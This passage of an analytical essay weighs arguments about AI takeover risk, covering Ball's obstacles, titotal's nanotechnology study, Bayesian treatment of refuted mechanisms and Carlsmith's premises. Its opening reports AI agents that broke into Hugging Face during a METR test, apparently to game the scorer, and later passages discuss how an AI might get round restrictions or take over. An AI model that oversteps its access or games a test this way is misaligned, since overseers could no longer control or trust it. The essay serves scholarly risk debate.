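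In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) doing things nobody had authorised. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. People who warn about AI can read such cases as the milder trouble they would expect from their premises. Sceptics can read them as familiar test-gaming, since METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked. They can also read them as faults that developers can find and fix before AIs become more powerful.

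### Intelligence and the other things a takeover needs

Dean Ball asks in his essay *2023* how an AI takeover would actually work. (He wrote the essay in 2026 and named it after the year he formed its main ideas.) He fully expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years. But he thinks such a machine would fail to take over the world even if it wanted to and nobody had installed safeguards.

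Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, which he distinguishes from knowledge. He imagines a child in ancient Greece who is raised by Aristotle and grows up to have an IQ of 1,000. He doubts that this child would invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the world don't follow from first principles. People have to discover them by experiment, which takes time and often money. Other knowledge is hard to get because it is secret or no single person has it. Ball says that no employee of the chipmaker TSMC has all of the company's knowledge, and that some of it can't be written down.

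Ball also thinks that some processes cannot be predicted any faster than they happen. Suppose a dry planet is about to get an atmosphere and rain, and someone asks a superintelligence exactly where the planet's rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. Ball argues that even the superintelligence would have to wait 50 years to find out. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*, and Ball expects it in complex systems such as cells, ecosystems and economies.

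A takeover would therefore need capital, success in dealing with unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge that nobody can deduce, and a way past many procedures with human oversight. Ball doesn't think any one of these obstacles is decisive, but together they convince him that an existential catastrophe from AI is highly unlikely.

How unlikely this is depends on probabilities that he doesn't give. If an AI had a 70% chance of getting past each of the four obstacles, and the chances were independent, it would get past them all about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). With a 30% chance at each, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent, because an AI that had made a lot of money could pay for experiments and hire people who know the secrets.

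The river example also requires more precise prediction than a takeover would. Ball explicitly asks where the water will be exactly, though a good geologist could say a lot from a map about roughly where it might end up. Someone carrying out a plan can often manage with rough predictions and correct them along the way.

The obvious reply to Ball is that an AI wouldn't need to be omnipotent to defeat humanity, only better than the people trying to stop it. People already raise capital, run experiments and act in economies they can't predict, and some have conquered large parts of the world. An AI might not have to overcome these obstacles if governments and companies had already put it in charge of factories, laboratories and weapons. Ball himself has argued for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would ease one of the bottlenecks he cites.

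But even if an AI were smarter than us, it wouldn't necessarily be capable enough to take over. Greater ability is enough to win at chess, where the only obstacle is the other player, but some of Ball's obstacles aren't opponents. An experiment that depends on cells growing, for example, can't finish before they have grown, however clever its designer. People are far more intelligent than rats and still haven't rid their cities of them, although they have wiped out many other species without trying. To show that an AI would be smart enough, someone has to say what a takeover requires and how far intelligence can make up for whatever else the AI lacks.

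Ball says that he too would support banning AI development if he thought an AI could go almost instantly from what people now know about molecular nanotechnology to the finished technology. His own view therefore depends on nanotechnology, whatever role it plays for people who expect disaster, and a physicist had already looked into it.

### A mechanism that somebody checked

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined the diamond-like machines in Yudkowsky's lower-bound scenario. titotal, whose chess experiment came up earlier, simulates matter at the nanoscale for a living. He found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but that scientists had worked on the technology behind it, which they call *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*.

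In mechanosynthesis, a tool would push chosen atoms together at chosen places, whereas chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. In theory, the tool could build a machine atom by atom, perhaps a tiny factory that could copy itself. In the early 2000s, the theorists Freitas and Merkle led a project to make such a factory. They expected to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

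One of the project's papers used computer simulations to test whether a tool could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal explains that this is harder than laying a brick because a tool can't grip a single atom by friction. It has to form a chemical bond with the atom and then break that bond. A bricklayer working this way would have to glue his hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall and then rip his hand away.

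In the simulations, the carbon bonded to the surface easily. But detaching the tool from the carbon took more energy than detaching the carbon from the surface, so the carbon tended to come away with the tool. A tool with a germanium tip failed in four runs out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that met tip to tip would also fuse together. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this surprising but said he didn't know enough about that part of the method to judge it.

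Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that his team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Without a good image, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. Part of the problem was the microscope's tip, which has to stay sharp down to the last atom. The team could restore a damaged tip on silicon by pushing it into the surface, but when working on diamond they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They turned to silicon, where they operated a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the project ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing a few carbon atoms on diamond.

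titotal guesses that at the current rate of research such factories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. His study is a good example of what this view asks for. Hardly anyone could have deduced from general claims about intelligence that a blunt microscope tip would hold up the work, and the project's own theorists hadn't foreseen it. As he says in the discussion on LessWrong, he examined one method that Yudkowsky had proposed and never claimed to have debunked AI risk as a whole.

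Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that titotal mostly answered a different question. He accepts that human researchers may well be decades away, but he wants to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that a self-copying factory of diamond-like material is physically possible, while titotal says 0 to 10%. If the factory can use any material, Kokotajlo says 95% and titotal says over 95%.

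Kokotajlo and titotal agree less than it seems from these last figures, because they have different things in mind. Kokotajlo means a programmable machine far more impressive than ordinary living things. titotal means anything self-replicating that is more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and he has no idea how much more impressive it could be.

They also disagree about speed. titotal thinks experiments would slow down a superintelligence working in secret. It would either have to work at the pace of people in a laboratory, who might tip off the authorities, or first build an automated laboratory, which he expects to take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence with the help of an obedient nation might need a year or two to build one. He guesses that there is a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it will be made of diamond-like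 material. He admits he made up the first figure and suspects titotal made up his own. The Nottingham evidence can't settle this part of the dispute, because it concerns what a few people managed with ordinary equipment.

A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of the post says that even a superintelligence could not make such a small device work if forming the necessary bonds took more energy than the device could store. titotal mostly describes what people have found difficult. Some of these difficulties, such as the tools that fuse together, might lead to a physical argument of this sort, but nobody has worked it out.

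Another commenter thinks that one version of the story, in which an AI kills everyone without any warning, requires nanotechnology. An AI with self-copying factories could quickly make its own computers and wouldn't depend on people for anything. Without such factories, it would first have to take over or build mines, power stations and supply chains, and people might notice. If this is right, titotal's study makes an attack without warning seem less likely, but it is less relevant to an attack with visible preparations.

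Yudkowsky joined the discussion to say that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria. Covalent bonds are the strong kind in which atoms share electrons. He had found that "diamondoid" made people worry that there was no known way to assemble diamond. The new phrase covers many more materials, so the failure with diamond no longer bears on it directly. But a chemist also has less to check, and strong bonds were part of the problem in the simulations, where the tool failed to release its cargo.

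Commenters on LessWrong argued over whether people should become less confident in a predicted danger when its proposed mechanism is refuted and another is offered instead. In one commenter's example, Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but the commenter thinks we should trust her forecast somewhat less. Another commenter replies that the original warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one thing he might attack. The first commenter answers that if people had chosen ten plans as the clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten turned out to be impossible, everyone should become less worried, so ruling out one should make them at least slightly less worried. This seems right, unless the plans were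 never evidence for the danger.

### Arguments with spare supports

The blogger 1a3orn wrote an essay about *undefeatable* arguments for AI doom. According to Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the essay claims that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea spreads well than because of any particular argument. Gyges also takes from the essay that having many arguments is not in itself a merit.

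A position with many interchangeable supports can survive every refutation even if its defenders are honest. Suppose a defender has five arguments for a conclusion and thinks any one of them would be enough. Each time a critic refutes one of the first four, the defender can truthfully reply that others remain. But if the defender is exactly as confident after four refutations as at the start, those four arguments weren't adding to that confidence. It rested either entirely on the fifth argument or on something else, and the critic could have saved a lot of time by asking which.

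A claim can reasonably rest on many supports. Geologists could give up any one method of dating rocks and still know that the Earth is very old. Their confidence is reasonable because each method could have given a different answer but didn't. Arguments that people think up for a conclusion they already hold are weaker evidence, because a clever person can produce plenty of them whether or not the conclusion is true. This also applies to arguments that doom is impossible.

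*Varieties of doom* makes a related complaint about the conclusion, which is that "doom" covers a range of outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. It calls the result a "seven way motte-and-bailey". In a motte-and-bailey, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Because "doom" can mean any of seven outcomes, people can appear to agree that it is coming while expecting different things. A critic who shows that one outcome is unlikely may then learn that the other person was worried about another.

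Gyges tries to keep only objections to doom that would considerably strengthen the case for it if they were wrong. One is that modern AI uses too much energy to rapidly improve itself in somebody's basement. Gyges considers this the shakiest objection on the list, because future algorithms or computers might be much more efficient.

Gyges complains that people who think doom is inevitable have given no comparable account of what would prove them wrong, and that they haven't changed their minds in response to AI's need for energy or language models' grasp of human values. Gyges infers too quickly that their view doesn't come from evidence. Some people never relied on the basement story, and others may have seen new reasons for concern that outweighed the good news. *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* also names the premises to suspect if its conclusion is wrong.

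### When nobody can build the model

People who demand a demonstrated mechanism assume that someone could demonstrate it if it were real. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) question this assumption in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to help anyone decide.

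Their rocket example shows their method most clearly. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob don't need a perfect model to examine his argument, but they need one in which the Moon moves. If the model leaves that out, they can't use it to find out whether Bob is right, however carefully they work through it.

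The argument for extinction that Kovarik and colleagues examine has four parts. People will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, an AI with imperfect goals will have reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources, doing this to the extreme would kill everyone, and restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI. Each part puts a requirement on the model:

- It can't treat ideas such as "human" or "harm" as simple labels, because the difficulty of defining them is what the first part is about.
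- Almost anything in it must be open to change or destruction.
- It must include an outcome that represents human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash doesn't qualify.
- It must give the AI at least one way around its restrictions, such as other agents it can influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physical parts of the world, or features its designers don't know about.

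The modeller must also have tried to represent reality, since anyone can invent a world in which the argument succeeds or fails. To prove anything, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy in the model. They can do this for some forms of poker and for toy problems, but those leave out most of what matters. The real world has all the required features, but nobody can work out the best strategy in it. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complicated for anyone to analyse.

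Experiments may not settle the question, because testing the hypothesis directly could mean building the AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to tell whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

If they are right, the lack of a good model is weak evidence of safety, because we would expect to lack one whether AI were dangerous or safe. But for the same reason it isn't evidence of danger, and it makes near-certainty hard to justify on either side. This argument also doesn't answer Barnett and colleagues, who asked only for predictions about AIs too weak to kill anyone.

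Kovarik and colleagues give two reasons the risk may be smaller or easier to study than this suggests. Their hypothesis concerns an AI that can pursue its goal without limit, and such an AI may be impossible to build. Researchers may also be able to split the question into independent parts simple enough to model one at a time. For instance, they could study whether an AI can get around a particular kind of restriction, without having to model human extinction.

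## How much of a risk estimate a refuted mechanism removes

The commenter who wrote about the sinking ship thought that ruling out one plan for sinking it should make people at least slightly less worried, but didn't say how much less. Ruling out the plan could remove almost none of the worry or nearly all of it, depending on how that plan relates to the other ways the ship could sink. The worked examples use simple arithmetic and illustrative probabilities to show the differences.

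### Routes that exclude one another

Suppose a ship has an 8% chance of sinking because its boilers explode, a 4% chance of sinking on a sandbar, and an 8% chance of sinking in some way nobody has described. It can sink in only one of these ways, so the chances add up to 20%. An expert then shows the boilers are sound, and a pilot shows there is no sandbar.

Out of 100 equally likely futures, the ship would sink in 20 and arrive in 80. The expert and the pilot have ruled out 12 of the futures in which it sinks. It sinks in 8 of the remaining 88, so the risk is now about 9%.

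In general, if a risk *P* includes a route of probability *p*, and somebody rules that route out, the new risk is (*P* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). The numerator is the risk that remains, and the denominator is the total probability that remains. For the ship, this is (0.20 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.08/0.88, or about 0.09.

If the unlisted routes instead had only a 1% chance between them, the risk would start at 13%, and the same two refutations would reduce it to 0.01/0.88, or about 1%. So two people can accept everything the expert and the pilot found and still give estimates that differ by a factor of eight. More evidence about boilers won't bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about the routes that nobody has described.

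### How much to leave for unlisted routes

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear reactors, had objected that any such list is finite, while the possible scenarios are infinite. They were worried only about the scenarios the list's compilers hadn't thought of.

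Kaplan and Garrick agreed that a list of scenarios can leave some out, but they thought this was a bad argument against reactors, since any alternative would have unlisted scenarios too. They added a category called "other" for every scenario not otherwise listed, and asked what probability it should have.

They proposed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to answer this. It starts from a *prior*, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted that evidence. One piece of evidence about the "other" category is always available: nothing in it has happened yet.

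The value of that evidence depends on the length of the operating record, which is short for a new technology. If unlisted causes wrecked a reactor once in every 100 years of operation on average, there would be less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 years without such an accident, so 500 years without one would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the rate were once in every 10,000 years, there would be a 95% chance of 500 years without an accident, and that record would be little help in distinguishing the rate from zero.

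Engineers add a surprise to the list as soon as it happens, so the "other" category always shows no accidents, however many surprises there have been. A better guide is how often accidents have had causes that were missing from the list at the time, as at Edenville. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) warn in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the known causes can be a small fraction of the total, especially for new systems, and give the Space Shuttle as an example. In *Developing probabilistic safety performance margins for unknown and underappreciated risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016) add a margin to the calculated risk to account for this gap.

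This is a reason to doubt an estimate that gives 12% to the named routes and only 1% to everything else. But everyone already knew that a Space Shuttle could fail, so its history can help people divide a risk between listed and unlisted causes but is much less help in arguments about whether a risk exists.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, think that nobody can put a probability on undiscovered failures. Their example comes from a Texas power plant, where a reactor shut down unexpectedly on December 18, 1995. Its 57 control rods should have dropped all the way into the core, but three of them stopped a few inches short. The rods had passed a drop test after the last refuelling. Engineers later worked out that fuel assemblies of a new design had become liable to buckle after exposure to radiation. (The designers had allowed enough margin that the reactor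 stayed safely shut down anyway.)

Wortman and Kee argue that engineers can calculate probabilities only for events that their current information describes, which excludes undiscovered failures. They would rather rely on generous safety margins and several layers of protection. But they also say that calculations which omit undiscovered failures always come out too optimistic, so they don't think the right figure is zero. Anyone who has to decide whether to run a reactor will give these failures some weight, if only by choosing how much safety margin to build in. Wortman and Kee may be right that no calculation can supply that weight, but then whoever chooses it should say what they assumed.

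### Routes that can replace one another

A saboteur who can't blow up the boilers will try something else, so subtracting the full risk assigned to each refuted route will understate the remaining risk. That risk depends on whether at least one of his plans would work.

Suppose he has ten possible plans, each with an independent 30% chance of being workable. The chance that all ten are unworkable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that he has at least one workable plan. Ruling out one plan lowers that chance to 96%. Ruling out five lowers it to 83%, and ruling out nine lowers it to 30%. The first refutation therefore removes about one percentage point, while the tenth removes thirty.

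These figures fit the view that a scenario only illustrates the danger, but they assume that a saboteur is aboard. If the chance of that is only 1%, the risk is just under 1% both before and after the first refutation, and the critic would do better to investigate whether any of the passengers is a saboteur.

The figures also depend heavily on the plans being independent. Suppose each plan still has a 30% chance of working, but all ten require a key to the engine room, which the saboteur has a 50% chance of getting. With the key, each plan has a 60% chance of working, so at least one almost certainly will. The total risk is therefore about 50%. Changing the lock would remove all of it, while refuting nine of the plans would still leave a 30% risk. In the dispute about AI, self-copying factories might be necessary for any attack without warning, but only one of many possible routes to a slower,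 visible takeover.

### Learning from a run of refutations

So far we have assumed that each plan has a fixed chance of working. But if critics examine eight plans and none works, people should begin to suspect that plans of this kind rarely work. We can allow for this by treating the success rate as unknown.

Someone who has no idea what the rate is might start by considering every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *k* failures and no successes, the chance that the next plan fails is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). After eight failures this is 9/10, and if the next plan fails too, the chance for the one after it is 10/11.

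Suppose nine plans remain unexamined. The chance that they all fail is 9/10 × 10/11 × … × 17/18. Each top number except the first cancels with the bottom number before it, which leaves 9/18, or one half. So after eight refutations, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the other nine plans works, down from 90% before anyone examined the first eight. If everyone had known that the rate was 30%, the eight failures would have given no information about the remaining plans, and the figure would have stayed at 96%.

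A sceptic might begin as if she had already seen 98 such plans fail (a Beta(1,99) prior, where the uniform prior is Beta(1,1)). After eight more failures, she puts the chance that the next nine all fail at 107/(107 + 9), or about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance that at least one works. Her estimate was also about 8% before the eight refutations. She expected them, so she has learned hardly anything from them.

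Both people have updated correctly on the same evidence, but one says 50% and the other says 8% because they started with different priors. After a thousand failed plans they would nearly agree, at just under 1%, but nobody is going to examine that many.

The uniform prior isn't neutral, because someone who starts with it is already 90% sure, before looking at anything, that at least one of nine plans will work. The result also depends on how people count the plans. If they divide the nine unexamined plans into ninety more specific ones, the same formula gives 91% instead of 50%, and the sceptic's estimate rises from 8% to 46%. There is no natural way to count the plans included in "sabotage the engine". Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar problem with models of AI risk that have several layers of protection. He argues that for someone who is indifferent between the possibilities,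 the relationship between the layers makes the probability of disaster higher than it first seems.

The calculation also treats the eight refuted plans as a fair sample of the seventeen, which they may not be. If the people giving the warning put forward their best plans first, the rest are probably worse, and the eight failures should count for more than the formula allows. The failures should count for less if critics chose the easiest targets, and if critics examined only plans that everyone already knew were hopeless, the first person should stay at 90%. Nielsen's point that responsible people will keep the most dangerous details private suggests another reason to give the failures less weight.

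### The chance that the argument is wrong

A refutation can itself be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines what the possibility of error implies for scientific reports that put the probability of a catastrophe extremely low. Such a report gives the probability if its argument is sound, but readers want the overall probability, allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed.

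Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Either *X* happens and the argument is sound, or *X* happens and it isn't. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

Each of these can be split by the same multiplication as the flood and the blocked spillway. Writing P(*X*|*A*) for the probability of *X* given *A*, this gives

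P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure and accounts for nearly all of it. The same worry arose about particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰.

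One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is probably generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, because each can fail:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside.
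- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on this simple arithmetic.

If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% likely to be adequate given the theory, and the calculations 99% likely to be right, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion, and each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million.

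P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Critics of the rule say that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply gives mechanisms a role even for people who distrust precise calculations, because they still need a way to distinguish the old dam from the pencil. A rough account of how the dam could fail is enough, and so is a general premise that applies to dams but not to pencils.

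The rule also applies to critics. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the expert and the pilot made a mistake that undoes both refutations. If unlisted routes have an 8% chance, the risk after the refutations rises from about 9.1% to 0.95 × 9.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 9.6%. If unlisted routes have only a 1% chance, it rises from about 1.1% to 0.95 × 1.1% + 0.05 × 13%, or about 1.7%. The possibility of error matters more in the second case because the refutations had removed a larger share of the risk.

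Ord and colleagues note that the rule is symmetric, so doubt about an argument also lowers a very high estimate. Suppose an argument concludes that disaster is 99% certain, and a reader would put the chance at 5% without it. If she thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound, her estimate should be 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.05, or about 71%. If she thinks it is 20% likely to be sound, her estimate should be about 24%, and if somebody refutes it completely, she goes back to 5%. To reach 95%, she would have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a long argument about something that has never happened.

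Doubting a reassuring report can turn a negligible risk into one that people should act on, while doubting an alarming argument often leaves a risk that they should still act on, since a 24% chance of disaster is terrible. Someone whose alarming argument has been weakened may therefore be tempted to fall back on a small probability and say that it is enough to justify action.

### Claiming a small probability without an argument

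Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) builds on Ord and colleagues to defend longtermism, the view that much of what matters about our actions is their effect on the distant future. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in models of the future in which little is at stake and 1% in a model in which an enormous amount is. The stakes are then still enormous on average, unless another possibility with equally large stakes points the other way. To show that the stakes are low, a critic would have to show that the high-stakes model is "vanishingly" unlikely, not just probably false.

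Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to this way of answering critics. His main example is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Many longtermist arguments need something like this, because preventing one catastrophe achieves little if another soon follows. Thorstad considers the hypothesis implausible to begin with and thinks nobody has given enough evidence for it. He complains that, instead of supplying more evidence, its defenders often give it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and point out that this is all they need.

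*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar argument about population. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future will contain 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. A critic would have to believe that a very large future is extremely unlikely.

Thorstad thinks that claims with enormous stakes may well have tiny probabilities. Anyone can invent one, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He wouldn't give this a 1% chance, or even one in 10¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred of them can have a 1% chance each, and people could think of far more. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In its strong form, the risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps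 10,000 to 100,000, and stay low for a million years or more.

He adds that each time people make this move, the case becomes less likely. If a case needs two independent assumptions and each has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is one in 10,000. With a dozen such assumptions, it is one in 10²⁴.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that his 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this might undermine the case for reducing existential risk. Chappell thinks that conclusion doesn't follow. He also objects to treating Thorstad's priors as the default that everyone else must argue against, which he calls "stacking the deck". He accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it deserves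 one, but he doesn't think the time of perils hypothesis does.

Thorstad answered that academic philosophers already know how expected value works. He leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because the arguments in them wouldn't adequately support a figure, and he wants readers to judge for themselves how much weaker the case for the hypothesis has become.

Some of the other participants thought the carols were a poor comparison. One pointed out that endless carols are a much more specific outcome than a general fall in risk, and that people want to survive and will work towards it, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. That is a good reason to give the time of perils hypothesis a higher probability, and it is the kind of direct argument Thorstad was asking for.

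Chappell makes his positive case in an earlier post, *x-risk agnosticism*. One can estimate the risk of a global catastrophe by extrapolating from humanity's survival so far, deferring to experts on each danger, or judging the arguments directly. He doesn't know which approach is best, so he spreads his confidence across them and estimates the risk this century at between 0.1% and 5%, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". He thinks no single objection could refute every approach, so an objection might lower his estimate from 1% to 0.1% but not to zero.

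Some objections change an average of this kind more than others. Suppose four approaches have equal weight and put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, for an average of about 2.8%. Completely refuting the most optimistic approach raises the average to 3.7%, while refuting the most pessimistic lowers it to about 0.4%. Spreading confidence across several approaches therefore keeps the estimate from being eliminated, but a single good objection to the most pessimistic approach can still remove most of it.

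The weights need defending too. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, gives a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. People often have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who worried about the Space Shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use whatever experts can tell them. It also dismisses the worry about tiny probabilities in the case of AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. But if an expert's estimate comes from the disputed argument, it isn't independent support for that argument.

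Chappell is right about what follows from a 1% chance, but somebody has to justify the 1%, as Thorstad argues. After a critic refutes a mechanism, its defender may still be justified in assigning the risk a small probability, as long as that probability rests on something the critic hasn't refuted, such as a general premise supported by evidence or another mechanism that nobody has ruled out. Saying that one can't be sure isn't enough, because the same is true of far-fetched risks.

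### When refuting the mechanism is enough

A critic can dismiss a danger by refuting mechanisms alone if the list of mechanisms is complete. If a ship could sink only because of its boilers or a sandbar, ruling out both leaves no risk, apart from the chance that whoever ruled them out made a mistake. But the critic has to argue separately that the list is complete. That is easier for a bank vault, whose builders know every opening, than for an old dam or a new technology, and it is hardest when an intelligent adversary is looking for openings the builders missed.

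The critic doesn't need a complete list of routes if the refutation removes something that every route requires, such as the water behind the dam. The requirement must also hold for routes that nobody has described, so the critic's reason for thinking it is shared matters. Noticing that all ten of the saboteur's known plans use the engine-room key isn't enough, because an eleventh plan might not. The critic could rule out such a plan by showing that nobody could damage the ship from outside the engine room.

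Refuting the mechanism is also enough when nothing else supported the claim, because only the ordinary risk for that kind of ship remains. That risk is close to zero for most ships, but not for a rusty ferry in typhoon season. Someone who feared the boilers can check whether she had another reason to worry by asking herself what she would have said about the voyage before she heard about them. If she would have been just as worried, she should be able to explain why, and the critic can then examine that reason.

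## Whether the general argument is a chain of steps or a set of independent routes

Someone who would have feared the voyage even with sound boilers must have a more general reason for worrying, and a critic can challenge that reason instead. General premises often depend on one another. "Unmaintained dams fail" gives a town reason to act only if its own dam is unmaintained and a flood would reach somebody's house. A critic could accept every account of how the dam might fail and still defeat the argument by showing that the flood wouldn't reach any houses.

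In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AIs with a wide variety of goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost anything. Some researchers have tried to prove theorems to this effect, and Thorstad raises five challenges to them. If he is right, how much this weakens the general argument for AI risk depends on whether that argument gives any other reason to expect AIs to seek power.

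### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents the argument as a chain of premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, AIs that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. The AIs he has in mind make plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

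| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such AIs at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AIs that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AIs in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
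| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. He considered all these numbers rough. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and trying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

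He also warned that people using this method may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to imagine having really learned that the earlier ones are true. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the answer whatever the subject. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got nearly the same result (4.6%). But he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is weak evidence.

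His other warning is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Somebody might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or put one into use by accident. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk he was estimating, and he would add "a percentage point or two" for cases outside the six premises. (It is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right. If he set them too high, the true risk could be below 5%.)

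A step in this chain can contain several routes. Under the fifth premise, Carlsmith discusses how AIs might gain power by hacking, making money, hiring or persuading people, developing technology or using weapons, and says that these are only illustrations. Suppose a chemist convinced him that advanced nanotechnology was impossible, and he lowered his probability for the fifth premise from 40% to 35%. His total would fall from 5.1% to 4.5%. If an engineer convinced him instead that safe AIs would be just as easy to build as dangerous ones, his probability for the third premise would fall to zero, and so would the total.

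### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance of winning. When Yudkowsky criticised this estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

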